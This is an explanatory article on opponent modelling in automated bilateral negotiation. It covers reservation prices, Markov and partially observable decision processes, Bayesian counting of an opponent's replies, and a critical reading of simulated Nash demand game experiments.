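# Opponent modelling in automated bilateral negotiation as sequential decision-making under uncertainty

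## Bargaining with a counterpart whose limits and habits are unknown

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that builds software to bargain on someone's behalf, over the price of a good, the terms of a delivery contract or a share of a limited resource. Bilateral negotiation has two parties. The agent is the party whose decisions a designer is working out, and the opponent is the other party, which may be a program or a person and need not be hostile. The agent starts out knowing little about the opponent, and opponent modelling means estimating the missing facts from what the opponent does during the bargaining. Researchers published the first such models around 1997. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) reviews the work from then until 2014, and *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (de Jonge, 2025),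 an open textbook still in progress, has a chapter on the subject.

### Limits, issues and time

Suppose the agent is buying a used bicycle and will pay at most 100 euros, while the seller will accept 70 or more. These two figures are the parties' reservation prices, the worst prices they will accept. Any price between 70 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, and that range is the zone of agreement. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 70. The two gains always add up to 30, so the parties are bargaining over how to split that 30. If the seller's limit were 110 instead, there would be no zone of agreement, and the agent should find that out quickly and stop negotiating.

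The buyer knows only the 100. A seller who turns down 80 may have a limit of 90, or may have a limit of 70 and be holding out for more.

Most contracts settle more than a price. Each matter that the parties have to settle is an issue, and an outcome fixes one value for every issue. A utility function gives each outcome a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how much a party likes it. The commonest form in this literature is a weighted sum,

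u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙeₙ(ωₙ),

where ωᵢ is the value agreed on issue *i*, eᵢ scores that value on its own, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The form is easy to compute with. Its cost is that it cannot express a party for whom, say, fast delivery matters only if the price is high.

Weights matter because parties who weight issues differently can both gain by trading one issue for another. Suppose the buyer puts a weight of 0.8 on price and 0.2 on delivery, and the seller puts 0.3 on price and 0.7 on delivery. The buyer wants a low price and fast delivery, the seller wants a high price and slow delivery, and each scores 1 on an issue when it gets its way and 0 when it doesn't. A high price with fast delivery is then worth 0.2 to the buyer and 0.3 to the seller, while a low price with slow delivery is worth 0.8 and 0.7. Both prefer the second deal, but if neither knows the other's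 weights, they may well settle on the first. An outcome is Pareto optimal when neither party can gain except at the other's expense.

If the parties fail to agree, each falls back on its disagreement outcome, the best it can get elsewhere. In a negotiation over several issues, the utility of that outcome is called the reservation value and serves as the equivalent of a reservation price. A rational party neither offers nor accepts a deal whose utility to it is below this value.

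Negotiations can put agents under time pressure through deadlines and discounting. A deadline is the last moment at which the parties can agree. Discounting makes an agreement worth less the later it is reached. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a deal of utility *u* in round *k* is worth u · δᵏ. Baarslag and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the opponent walking away with probability 1 − δ in each round. The equivalence holds only if disagreement is worth zero. Without time pressure, an agent could try one proposal after another until it had found everything the opponent would accept. A deadline limits how many proposals it can try, and discounting lowers the value of the deal the longer it searches.

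### Two protocols

A protocol is the set of rules for who may do what, and when. Under alternating offers, one party proposes an outcome, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or leaves. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyses a version in which parties are not bound by their earlier offers and the exchange could in principle go on forever. Software agents normally work to a deadline.

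In the bicycle example, the buyer offers 60. The seller refuses and asks for 95. The buyer refuses that and offers 75, which the seller accepts because it is above its limit of 70 and holding out longer looks risky. The buyer gains 25 and the seller 5. If each refusal had reduced the remaining gains by a tenth, the buyer would have gained 20.25 and the seller 4.05.

In the Nash demand game, both parties demand a share of a sum at the same moment instead of taking turns. If the demands fit within the sum, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2024) uses a sum of 10 Czech crowns and allows whole-number demands from 1 to 9. If the agent demands 6 and the opponent 4, they receive those amounts. If the opponent demands 5 instead, the total is 11 and neither receives anything. Demands of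 5 and 3 succeed but leave 2 crowns unclaimed.

Players can't learn from a single round of the demand game, so Guy and colleagues have the same two players repeat it for 60 rounds, each seeing the other's demand after each round. Under alternating offers, a refused offer for the bicycle loses some time, but the sale can still go through. In the repeated demand game, an excessive demand loses all of that round's money, though the players have another 10 crowns to divide in the next round.

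### Why the agent has to infer

Negotiators keep quiet about what they want even where openness would leave both of them better off. In the example with price and delivery, an honest exchange of weights would take them straight to the better deal. But a seller who admits to a limit of 70 should expect an offer of 70, or perhaps 71, and no movement after that. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, explain that revealing a reservation price is generally unwise because the other side can then force a deal at that price.

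Negotiating parties cannot bargain without making offers, and their offers reveal information. An offer is presumably acceptable to the party that makes it. A party that concedes on delivery long before it concedes on price probably cares more about price. When a seller comes down from 95 to 85 and then to 82, the shrinking steps suggest that its limit is not far below 82.

None of these inferences is safe by itself. An opening demand of 95 could come from a seller with a limit of 90 who starts close to it, or from one with a limit of 70 who starts high. To infer the limit from the offer, the agent has to assume something about how sellers behave, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate will be too. The amount of evidence also varies. Hindriks and Tykhonov put a typical negotiation at about 5 to 30 moves, each of which carries little information, whereas Baarslag and colleagues describe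 software agents that may exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute. A method that needs hundreds of observations may suit these fast exchanges but be useless in a negotiation of 30 moves.

### The four things that agents learn

Although existing opponent models use a variety of techniques, Baarslag and colleagues found that they all learn some combination of just four attributes: the opponent's acceptance strategy, deadline, preference profile and bidding strategy.

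The acceptance strategy is the rule by which the opponent accepts or refuses an offer. When price is the only issue, the agent can determine which offers the opponent could accept from the opponent's reservation price alone, which most methods estimate from how the opponent's concessions shrink toward zero. With several issues, offers cannot be ordered so simply, so the agent estimates the probability that the opponent would accept a particular offer, for instance from how similar it is to offers the opponent has made or accepted before.

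Knowing the opponent's deadline is useful because a party tends to concede sharply just before its time runs out. An agent that can wait longer can stall and collect those concessions. The preference profile is how the opponent values the possible outcomes, including the weights that made the trade between price and delivery possible. The bidding strategy is the rule that generates the opponent's offers. Some rules depend only on time, such as holding firm until the last moment or dropping quickly towards the party's limit. Others, such as tit for tat, answer the agent's concessions with similar ones.

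These four unknowns are related. Many programs accept an offer exactly when it is worth more to them than the one they were about to send, so an agent that can predict such an opponent's next offer can also predict which offers it will accept. Deadline and reservation price are also related. Most methods for estimating either one assume that the opponent follows a particular kind of concession schedule, and they handle only one issue. Baarslag and colleagues listed estimating deadlines in negotiations over several issues as an open problem.

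A reservation price or a set of weights is a fixed fact about the opponent. To choose its next offer, the agent must use such facts to forecast the opponent's response, and then plan with that forecast.

### Bargaining as a decision problem

In a negotiation, the agent's best offer depends on what the opponent will do, which in turn depends on what the opponent expects of the agent. Equilibrium theories of bargaining resolve this circularity by assuming that both parties are fully rational and know a good deal about each other. Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, instead treated the opponent as an uncertain part of the problem, about which the agent holds probabilities. This simplification ignores the possibility that the opponent is making forecasts of its own. They argued for treating negotiation as sequential decision-making because offers come in rounds and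 each offer brings a reply. The agent can revise its beliefs before it decides again, so it does not need a complete picture at the start.

The standard mathematical form for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has the following parts:

- a set of states S, where a state *s* records whatever about the present situation matters for what comes next, such as the latest offers and the number of rounds left;
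- a set of actions A, here the offers or demands open to the agent;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*;
- a reward R(s′, s, a), what the agent earns in that step, for example its gain from a sale.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If an older offer still affects the opponent's behaviour, the designer has to include it in the state.

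A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Over N rounds its expected total reward is the average, over all the ways in which events might unfold, of

R(s₂, s₁, a₁) + R(s₃, s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ₊₁, sₙ, aₙ), with n = N,

and the best policy is the one that makes this average largest. Backward induction finds it by starting at the end. Write Vₜ(s) for the most that the agent can expect to earn from round *t* onwards if it is in state *s*. After the last round there is nothing left to earn, so the value there is zero. For every earlier round,

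Vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′, s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: for each action, add what it earns now to what the resulting state is worth later, average over the opponent's possible replies, and keep the best action.

Suppose the buyer of the bicycle has two offers left and is choosing between 75 and 85. The seller accepts 75 with probability 0.3 and 85 with probability 0.8, a refusal leads to the next round, and no sale is worth zero. In the last round, offering 75 is worth 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 and offering 85 is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12, so the buyer should offer 85. In the round before, offering 75 is worth 7.5 + 0.7 × 12 = 15.9, because the seller refuses 70% of the time and the buyer then has a last round worth 12. Offering 85 is worth 12 + 0.2 × 12 = 14.4. The best plan is therefore to offer 75 first and then 85, whereas a buyer who considered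 only the current round would open with 85. If waiting a round reduces the gain by more than a quarter, opening with 85 becomes the better choice.

Bazaar, Zeng and Sycara's negotiation model, uses a recursion of the same kind but deducts a cost for sending each offer. Its results depend on the probabilities. Guy and colleagues point out that the transition model in bilateral bargaining is a model of the opponent, which the agent usually doesn't have in practice. The 0.3 and the 0.8 were assumed without evidence. They should also change as the seller responds, because a seller who has just refused 75 is more likely to have a high limit, and the chance that the same seller accepts 85 should fall.

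To keep track of what it does not know about the opponent, an agent needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the opponent's possible limits and habits. After each reply, the agent updates this belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the reply under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The rest of the subject concerns two questions: how to learn the opponent's reactions from the few offers and replies in a negotiation, and when learning is worth making a worse offer now. Suppose both players in the demand game have settled on 5 crowns each, with 60 rounds left. If the agent demands 7, this round fails and it loses 5 crowns. If the opponent is the sort that then backs down to 3 and stays there, the agent earns 2 crowns more in each of the remaining 59 rounds, or 118 in all. The attempt is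 therefore justified if the chance of facing such an opponent is a little over 4%, provided that failure does no lasting harm. If only one round remained after this one, the attempt would not be worthwhile even against an opponent certain to back down, because the agent would give up 5 crowns to gain 2.

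## Writing the opponent's reactions as a decision process

Bargaining is a game in the technical sense because each party's payoff depends on what both parties do. The general form is a stochastic game, which is like an MDP except that the next state depends on both parties' actions. If the agent takes action *a* and the opponent takes action *b* in state *s*, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) uses this form outside bargaining, for opponents of unknown rationality.

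Now suppose that the opponent follows a fixed rule π(b | s), which gives a probability to each of its actions in each state. Averaging over that rule gives

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. The left-hand side no longer contains *b*. It is an ordinary transition model, and the agent faces a one-player problem. The rules of the game are in P, which the agent knows, while everything it doesn't know about the opponent is in π. The best policy for this MDP is the best response to π. All this requires the opponent to keep to its rule, which an opponent that is itself learning will not do.

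### The demand game as a one-player problem

For the Nash demand game, Guy and colleagues use the previous round's pair of demands as the state. Demands range from 1 to 9, so there are 81 states. Suppose the agent last demanded 5 and the opponent 3, so the state is (5, 3). If the agent now demands 6 and the opponent 4, the next state is (6, 4). The agent chose the 6, so only the opponent's 4 was uncertain. The opponent chose without seeing the 6, so its demand can depend only on (5, 3). The transition model is therefore a table of nine probabilities for each of the 81 states, or 729 numbers. A table listing every combination of state, action and next state would need 59,049.

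To test their agent, Guy and colleagues modelled an opponent on published experiments with people. The opponent usually aims for the demand that would use up the whole sum while keeping the two shares in their previous proportion. If the last two demands added up to more than the sum and its own was 5 or less, it aims to repeat its own demand. It then draws a whole number from a bell curve around its target. For example, if the agent last demanded 5 out of 10 and the opponent 3, the target is 10 × 3/8 = 3.75. With a standard deviation of 1, the opponent then demands 3 with probability 0.30, 4 with probability 0.39 and 5 with probability 0.18.

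If one round remains and the agent wants only its own profit, it should demand 5. That succeeds with probability 0.97 and is worth 4.83 crowns on average, whereas a demand of 6 succeeds with probability 0.78 and is worth 4.70. With two rounds left, the agent should open with 6, which is worth 9.52 over both rounds, compared with 9.32 for opening with 5. Opening with 6 is better because of its effect on the opponent's next target. If the opponent demands 4 this round, a demand of 6 from the agent uses up the sum and the target stays at 4. A demand of 5 leaves a crown unclaimed, and the target rises to 4.44. The agent therefore can't plan each round separately, because its demand now affects how much the opponent will ask for later.

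### Alternating offers, where acceptance ends the process

Under alternating offers, the opponent sees the agent's offer before replying, so the reply depends on that offer as well as on the state. Acceptance ends the process. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats negotiation as a turn-based stochastic game. If the opponent's decision rule is fixed, the game also becomes an MDP for the agent.

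Let the state hold the round *t*, the agent's last offer *x* and the opponent's latest offer *y*. The agent can accept *y*, leave with its reservation value *r*, or make a new offer x′. After a new offer, the opponent accepts with probability α, leaves with probability λ, or makes the counter-offer y′ with probability β(y′). These probabilities all depend on the state and on x′. The agent's best expected result is then

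Vₜ(x, y) = max { u(y), r, maxₓ′ [ α·u(x′) + λ·r + Σ β(y′)·Vₜ₊₁(x′, y′) ] }.

Here α is the opponent's acceptance strategy and β its bidding strategy.

The buyer of the bicycle, who will pay up to 100, can expect to gain 15.9 by offering 75 and then 85. The buyer should therefore accept any asking price below 84.10, since accepting would gain more than 15.9. For example, accepting a price of 82 gains 18, while accepting 90 gains only 10. This threshold does not account for any better counter-offers the seller might still make, which would give the buyer more reason to wait.

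This version is harder to learn. With nine possible prices there are 729 combinations of *x*, *y* and *x*′, and each needs eleven probabilities (nine counter-offers, acceptance and leaving), or 8,019 in all. The first acceptance ends the negotiation, so the agent sees at most one acceptance and learns what the opponent would accept almost entirely from refusals.

### What the agent should be paid for

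The reward expresses the agent's aims, while the opponent's aims enter the MDP only through its replies. The simplest reward is the agent's own profit from the deal, or zero if there is no deal. With this reward, the agent's only reasons to hurry are the deadline and the risk that the opponent leaves.

A designer who wants quicker deals can penalise delay, either by discounting later gains or by subtracting a fixed cost per round, as Zeng and Sycara do. If a second round costs the buyer more than 3 euros, 85 becomes a better opening offer than 75. The two methods differ most when the possible gain is small. A fixed cost of 3 euros makes a gain of 2 euros not worth pursuing, whereas discounting shrinks the gain but keeps it positive.

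Guy and colleagues mix profit with joint efficiency. If the agent demands *a* and the opponent *b*, the reward is

R = (1 − ω) · profit − ω · |10 − a − b|,

where the weight ω lies between 0 and 1. With ω = 0.5, demands of 5 and 5 earn the agent 2.5. Demands of 5 and 3 earn it 1.5, because two crowns go unclaimed, and demands of 5 and 7 earn it −1. Guy and colleagues intend the second term to make players adjust to each other without exchanging messages.

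The second term takes no account of who gets the money, so ω does not measure generosity. A split of 9 and 1 scores the same on this term as a split of 5 and 5. In the state (5, 3) with one round left, an agent with ω = 1 demands 6 crowns, while an agent with ω = 0 demands 5. For the first agent, asking for one crown too many is no worse than leaving one unclaimed. The second agent seeks profit and would lose the whole round by asking for too much, so it is more careful.

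Guy and colleagues tested eleven values of ω for an agent that planned against their human-like opponent without learning. The agent's model of that opponent was blurred, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Over 60 rounds, the agent earned least at ω = 0.5 (84 crowns) and most at ω = 1 (218 crowns), even though its own profit had no weight at ω = 1. With an exact model and a plan covering the whole game, no other reward could yield more profit on average than profit itself, so the result must come at least partly from the blurred model, from planning only ten rounds ahead, or from chance. This is a reason to test rewards together with the model the agent will use, but it does not suggest that ω = 1 is best in general.

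### What the Markov assumption says about the opponent

Under the Markov assumption, the opponent draws its reply from the same probabilities whenever a state recurs, regardless of the round or how the parties reached that state. If the state is the last pair of demands, the opponent reacts only to the last round. The human-like opponent fits this description because Guy and colleagues built it that way, but many other opponents don't.

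Some opponents' reactions depend on how much time is left. A seller who holds out and then drops the price just before the deadline will answer the same pair of offers differently in round 3 and in round 58. Fatima and colleagues (2004) argue that deadlines strongly influence the outcome of a negotiation. Adding the round number to the state lets the model represent this dependence. It hardly complicates planning, since backward induction computes a separate value for every round anyway, but it makes learning harder because each state can now come up only once in a game. Using early, middle and late stages instead of round numbers leaves far fewer numbers to estimate, but the model will then spread a concession made in the last two rounds across the whole late stage.

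Other opponents imitate concessions, lowering their demand whenever the agent has just lowered its own. In the state (6, 5), the agent may have come down from 8 or gone up from 4, and such an opponent will concede only in the first case. The last pair of demands does not show which happened, so the state also has to include the agent's demand from the round before.

People can remember for longer than that. *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation* (Gal and Pfeffer) models how people reward others, or retaliate against them, for what they did in earlier rounds. An agent could keep the last two or three pairs of demands, but each added pair multiplies the number of states by 81. It could instead keep a rough score, say in five steps, of its own generosity so far. The score adds far fewer states, and it works if the opponent's reactions depend on something close to it.

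The sizes below are for the demand game with demands from 1 to 9 and 60 rounds.

| What the state contains | States | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Last pair of demands | 81 | 729 |
| Last pair and stage of the game (three stages) | 243 | 2,187 |
| Last pair and round number | 4,860 | 43,740 |
| Last pair and the agent's demand before that | 729 | 6,561 |
| Last pair and a five-step score | 405 | 3,645 |
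| Last two pairs | 6,561 | 59,049 |
| Last three pairs | 531,441 | 4,782,969 |
| Last pair and one of four hidden types | 324 | 2,916 |

A full game supplies 60 replies, but even the smallest table has more rows than that, so an agent that fills it by counting replies has to start from a prior guess. The agent can realistically fill the larger tables only if it has records of many earlier games or assumes that similar states get similar replies.

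The last row of the table covers a different kind of failure, in which the agent doesn't know which rule the opponent follows, even if that rule is simple.

### A random reply and an unknown opponent

The buyer's plan for the bicycle assumed that the seller accepts 75 with probability 0.3 and 85 with probability 0.8. These probabilities could fit two different situations.

In the first situation, all sellers are alike and decide independently each time, accepting 75 with probability 0.3 and 85 with probability 0.8. In the second, half of all sellers are relaxed and half are strict. A relaxed seller accepts 75 with probability 0.6 and always accepts 85. A strict seller never accepts 75 and accepts 85 with probability 0.6. The buyer's opening offer has the same odds of acceptance in both situations, because the average of 0.6 and 0 is 0.3 and the average of 1 and 0.6 is 0.8.

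The two situations differ after a refusal. If the seller who decides afresh refuses 75, the chance that 85 succeeds is still 0.8. In the second situation, a refusal of 75 makes it more likely that the seller is strict. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a relaxed seller falls from 1/2 to 2/7, and the chance that 85 succeeds falls to 0.71. Offering 75 and then 85 is still the best plan, but it is worth 15.0 instead of 15.9.

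Information about the seller also helps the buyer only in the second situation. A buyer who could tell the two kinds of seller apart would not waste an offer of 75 on a strict one, and would gain 16.8 on average. Against the seller who decides afresh, the buyer already knows everything there is to know and still can't predict the reply. More observations reduce ignorance about the opponent but not this randomness.

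Pooling records from many sellers into a single table can hide the difference, because the buyer will find the 0.3 and the 0.8 but miss that a refusal is evidence about the next reply.

### Hidden types and partial observability

The seller's type affects every reply, so it belongs in the state, but the buyer can't see it. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the state and the action. The agent bases its choice on its belief about the hidden part. If the type θ stays fixed during the negotiation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each reply as

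b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · p(reply | θ, s, a),

where *s* now stands for the visible part of the state and the sign ∝ for the usual rescaling. The belief sums up what all the earlier replies revealed about the type. Together with the visible offers, it therefore satisfies the Markov assumption again.

Using a belief over opponent types reduces the work of learning but increases the work of planning. Four types in the demand game need only 2,916 reply probabilities, but a belief over those types can take infinitely many values. Even if the agent rounds each probability in the belief to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible beliefs, and combining them with the 81 pairs of demands gives 23,166 situations to plan for.

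Hidden preferences fit the same scheme, with a type for each set of preferences the opponent might have. For three issues with weights in steps of a tenth, there are 66 possible sets of weights. Combining these with five possible reservation values gives 330 types. The agent must also assume how a party with given preferences would bargain, since preferences alone don't determine a reply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, allow the hidden part of the state to contain a whole model of the other agent, including its beliefs. This covers far more opponents, but in general agents can compute only approximate solutions.

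Paruchuri, Chakraborty, Zivan, Sycara, Dudik and Gordon proposed a POMDP model of negotiation in 2009. In *Inferring Personality Types for Better Automated Negotiation*, Pucha and Paruchuri (2020) credit this approach with capturing the step-by-step nature of negotiation and letting an agent refine its belief about the other party as it goes. They used it to infer personality, distinguishing four types: individualists, who want the most for themselves; cooperators, who want both sides to do well; competitors, who want to win by the widest margin; and altruists, who put the other party first.

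In Pucha and Paruchuri's model, the parties can exchange information as well as make offers. To keep the number of actions small, they sorted the available sentences into a few codes, such as giving information, repeating a proposal, conceding and agreeing. The state contains the opponent's type, both current proposals and the latest actions. The agent observes the opponent's action and one of four emotions, which gives 21 possible observations. Because the state includes the opponent's action, the agent observes that part of the state without error, and only the opponent's type stays hidden.

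Pucha and Paruchuri used IAGO, a platform for negotiations between people and software, to collect 30 transcripts for each of the four personalities. Players acted out one of the personalities while dividing gold, iron, bananas and spices with the platform's agent.

Pucha and Paruchuri then compared the POMDP agent with two MDP agents, one that knew the opponent's type and one that ignored types. The agent that ignored types earned the least expected reward, and the other two earned about the same. One would expect this order if the type matters and the POMDP agent can infer it, but the evidence is weak. They used the informed agent's actions to evaluate the POMDP agent, which helps explain why the two earned similar rewards. The reward was also a score for conceding or standing firm, which they set by hand for each personality, rather than the value of the goods.

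A separate test used only the belief updates. The agent started with even odds between two personalities, followed a transcript it had not seen in training, and was scored as correct if it ended with more than half its belief on the right one. It identified altruists with over 70% accuracy against every other type and cooperators with over 60%. For individualists and competitors, accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. With ten test transcripts per type, 60% means 12 right out of 20. Pucha and Paruchuri attribute the poor result to the similarity between the two personalities. An agent that confuses them may not lose much, since both react to its offers in much the same way.

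## Learning reactions by counting and planning on the estimate

The simplest way to learn an opponent's reactions is to count them. Guy and colleagues give their agent a starting guess for each of the 81 rows in the demand game's table of reply probabilities. After each round, the agent adds one to the entry for the reply it just saw, then plans as if the resulting table were correct. The agent needs no hypotheses about the opponent's personality or limits, but it does need data, and a game of 60 rounds provides little.

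### A belief made of counts

Take one state, and let θ₁ to θ₉ be the unknown probabilities that the opponent demands 1 to 9 in it. The agent needs a belief about all nine at once. Guy and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its density is proportional to

θ₁^(ν₁ − 1) · θ₂^(ν₂ − 1) · … · θ₉^(ν₉ − 1),

where ν₁ to ν₉ are positive numbers that the agent stores for that state.

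Suppose the opponent now demands 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ₄, the probability of that reply. This raises the exponent of θ₄ by one and leaves the others alone, so the new belief is again a Dirichlet distribution, with ν₄ + 1 in place of ν₄. The stored numbers therefore work as counts, and learning amounts to adding 1 to a single number after each round. The agent's estimate of each reply probability is the average under this belief, called the posterior mean:

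estimated probability of demand *b* = ν_b / (ν₁ + ν₂ + … + ν₉).

If the agent starts with one count for each of the nine demands, every estimate is 1/9, or about 0.11. After the opponent demands 4 twice in this state, the estimate for 4 rises to (1 + 2)/(9 + 2) = 3/11, or about 0.27, and the other eight each fall to 1/11, or about 0.09.

The other 80 rows stay as they were. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, call the assumption behind this parameter independence. If the prior belief treats the rows as unrelated, the updated belief does too. The assumption keeps the arithmetic easy but wastes evidence. An opponent who keeps demanding 4 after the pair (5, 4) would probably do much the same after (5, 5), yet the agent has to learn each row separately.

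The rules of the demand game partly make up for this. Because the opponent's reply doesn't depend on the agent's current demand, each observation of it applies to all nine demands the agent could have made. The players also see each other's demands after a failed round, so the agent learns as much about the opponent's reply from a failure as from a success.

The counts also show how sure the agent should be of each estimate. An entry with 3 counts out of 11 and one with 300 out of 1,100 both give an estimate of 0.27, but the standard deviation of the belief is 0.13 in the first case and 0.013 in the second. Guy and colleagues' planner uses only the estimate, so it treats the two entries the same.

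### How much the starting counts matter

Starting with one count per demand slows learning considerably, although it seems to assume nothing. If the opponent always gives the same reply in some state, the agent must see that reply seven times before its estimate of the reply's probability reaches one half. Dearden and colleagues point out that a Dirichlet belief can need many examples to establish that most outcomes are very unlikely. They describe an alternative prior, due to Friedman and Singer, which assumes that only a small subset of the outcomes can occur and reserves some probability for outcomes not yet seen.

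A designer can also use smaller starting counts. If each demand starts at 1/9, the whole row starts with the weight of one observation, and two replies of 4 raise the estimate for 4 to 0.70 instead of 0.27. The better choice depends on the opponent. The table below gives the expected squared error, summed over the nine probabilities, after five observations in one state. The human-like opponent in the table aims for a demand of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.

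| Opponent | Observed frequencies alone | Starting counts of 1/9 | Starting counts of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Always gives the same reply | 0 | 0.025 | 0.367 |

The larger counts work best against an opponent whose replies vary but very badly against one with a fixed habit. *Superiority of Bayes estimators over the MLE in high dimensional multinomial models* (2019) finds a similar trade-off in general. With five categories and five observations, the average error was 50% lower with starting counts of 1 than with the observed frequencies alone, and 28% lower with counts of 1/5. But the smaller counts improved on the observed frequencies for 99.8% of possible distributions, compared with 94.4% for the larger ones. The paper suggests that the smaller counts may be preferable with fewer than ten categories, or when one outcome may dominate.

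The starting counts would matter little with enough data, which *Bayesian inference* (2024) puts at a few counts per category. A single demand game falls far short of that, with 60 real counts against 729 starting counts. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) argues that in sparse tables the prior should weigh little compared with the data. But in a row that the agent has visited five times, the nine starting counts still outweigh the five real ones.

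The other option is to start from a better prior. Besides the flat prior, Guy and colleagues describe one with the shape of the human-like rule but a wider spread, and another that the agent builds from 30 preliminary rounds against the same opponent. A good prior helps most in states the agent has never visited, where it has no other information. With a flat prior, an agent entering a new state treats a demand of 9 as being as likely as a demand of 5.

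### Planning on the average

Before each round, the agent plans ten rounds ahead by backward induction, using its current estimates as the transition model. It makes the first demand in the plan, observes the reply and adds it to the table. Each plan involves 65,610 terms (10 rounds × 81 states × 9 demands × 9 replies), which an ordinary computer can process almost instantly.

This is certainty-equivalent planning. Price and Boutilier (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, call it probably the simplest scheme for an agent that learns a model and plans with it. If only one round remains, planning on the average loses nothing, because the expected reward of a demand depends only on the average probabilities. With more rounds to come, the plan ignores the fact that the agent will update its table after the next reply, and uses the current table for all ten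 rounds.

The reward again combines profit and joint efficiency as (1 − ω) · profit − ω · |10 − a − b|, where ω is the weight on efficiency.

To see how ω changes the agent's choice, suppose one round remains, the sum is 10, and the agent estimates that the opponent will demand 4 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. A demand of 5 always fits within the sum but leaves one crown unclaimed 80% of the time, so its expected reward is 5(1 − ω) − 0.8ω, or 5 − 5.8ω. A demand of 6 fits 80% of the time and otherwise exceeds the sum by one crown, so its expected reward is 4.8(1 − ω) − 0.2ω, or 4.8 − 5ω. The agent should demand 5 if ω is below 0.25 and 6 if it is above. A larger weight on efficiency thus makes this agent demand more, because a demand of 6 usually leaves nothing unclaimed.

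Guy and colleagues also write the reward out separately for demands that fit and demands that don't. In that version the penalty for a failed round is ω(10 − b), whereas the general formula above gives ω(a + b − 10). The difference matters because, with a penalty of ω(10 − b), the part of the reward that contains ω would be the same whatever the agent demanded, so ω could not affect its choice in a single round. The calculations here use the general formula, which fits the purpose that Guy and colleagues describe.

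### Five simulated tests

Guy and colleagues ran five tests, the first with an agent that plans without learning. All five used 60 rounds, the same eleven values of ω and a preset opening in which both players demand 3. In the first two tests, a planning agent faced the human-like opponent, which neither plans nor learns. In the other three, both players planned, each with its own ω. The figures below are averages over the values of ω, and the profits are totals for a whole game.

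| Test | Agent | Opponent | Agent's profit (crowns) | Opponent's profit (crowns) | Successful rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans with a fixed, blurred model of the opponent | Human-like | 131 | 142 | 51.5% |
| 2 | Plans and learns from a flat prior | Human-like | 181 | 185 | 66.4% |
| 3 | Plans with a fixed, flat model | Same as the agent | 219 | 219 | 76.6% |
| 4 | Plans and learns from a flat prior | Same as the agent | 267 | 267 | 92.2% |
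| 5 | Plans and learns from a trained prior | Same as the agent | 282 | 283 | 97.5% |

Learning was associated with higher profits for both the agent and its opponent, and with more successful rounds, in both settings. Against the human-like opponent, learning also made the choice of ω matter less. The agent's profit ranged from 84 to 218 crowns without learning and from 170 to 190 with it, so learning is useful when the designer doesn't know which weight to set. At its best weight, however, the agent without learning earned 28 crowns more than any learning agent, and 95% of its rounds succeeded, compared with at most 75% with learning, so a designer who knows that weight would do better without learning.

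Where both players planned, the improvement came mainly from pairs with low weights on efficiency. When both weights were at least 0.5, players with fixed models already succeeded in every round. Some pairings did much worse than average, and the lowest success rate was 52% in both Test 4 and Test 5, so the trained prior did not improve the worst case.

### Problems with the comparisons

Tests 1 and 2 differ in both the agent's starting model and whether it learned. The agent in Test 1 had a fixed but roughly correct model of the opponent, while the agent in Test 2 started from a flat table and learned. Guy and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning, which may be right, but testing an agent that started from Test 1's model and then learned would have separated the two effects. The trained prior in Test 5 raises a similar problem, because its 30 preliminary rounds give each player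 50% more data than in Test 4. The totals also exclude profits from those rounds, so they omit the cost of getting the prior.

Guy and colleagues also appear to have played only one game per weight for the first two averages. The two success rates correspond exactly to 340 and 438 successful rounds out of 660, and the average profits are all whole numbers divided by eleven. The difference of 98 rounds is large, but one game per weight is weak evidence of which weight is best.

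A more serious gap is the lack of a simple player for comparison. If the agent ignored the opponent and demanded 5 in every round, the human-like opponent's rule would settle into demanding 5 or less about 71% of the time. The agent would then earn about 212 crowns per game on average, more than the learning agent earned at any weight. Two players who both always demanded 5 would never fail and would earn about 300 crowns each, compared with 267 and 282 in the tests with learning. In a game with an obvious equal split, a learning agent should do at least as well as one that always demands half.

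Test 3 is hard to interpret. Under a fixed flat model, the opponent is equally likely to make any of the nine demands, whatever the state. A demand of 5 then has an expected profit of 25/9 crowns and an expected mismatch of 20/9, while demands of 4 and 6 have 24/9 and 21/9. Demanding 5 is therefore best by 1/9 at every value of ω, and the players' earlier demands make no difference to the plan. Two such players should succeed in every round, which would leave learning nothing to improve. However, the reported average success rate is 76.6%, with the failures at low weights, and the description of the model does not explain them.

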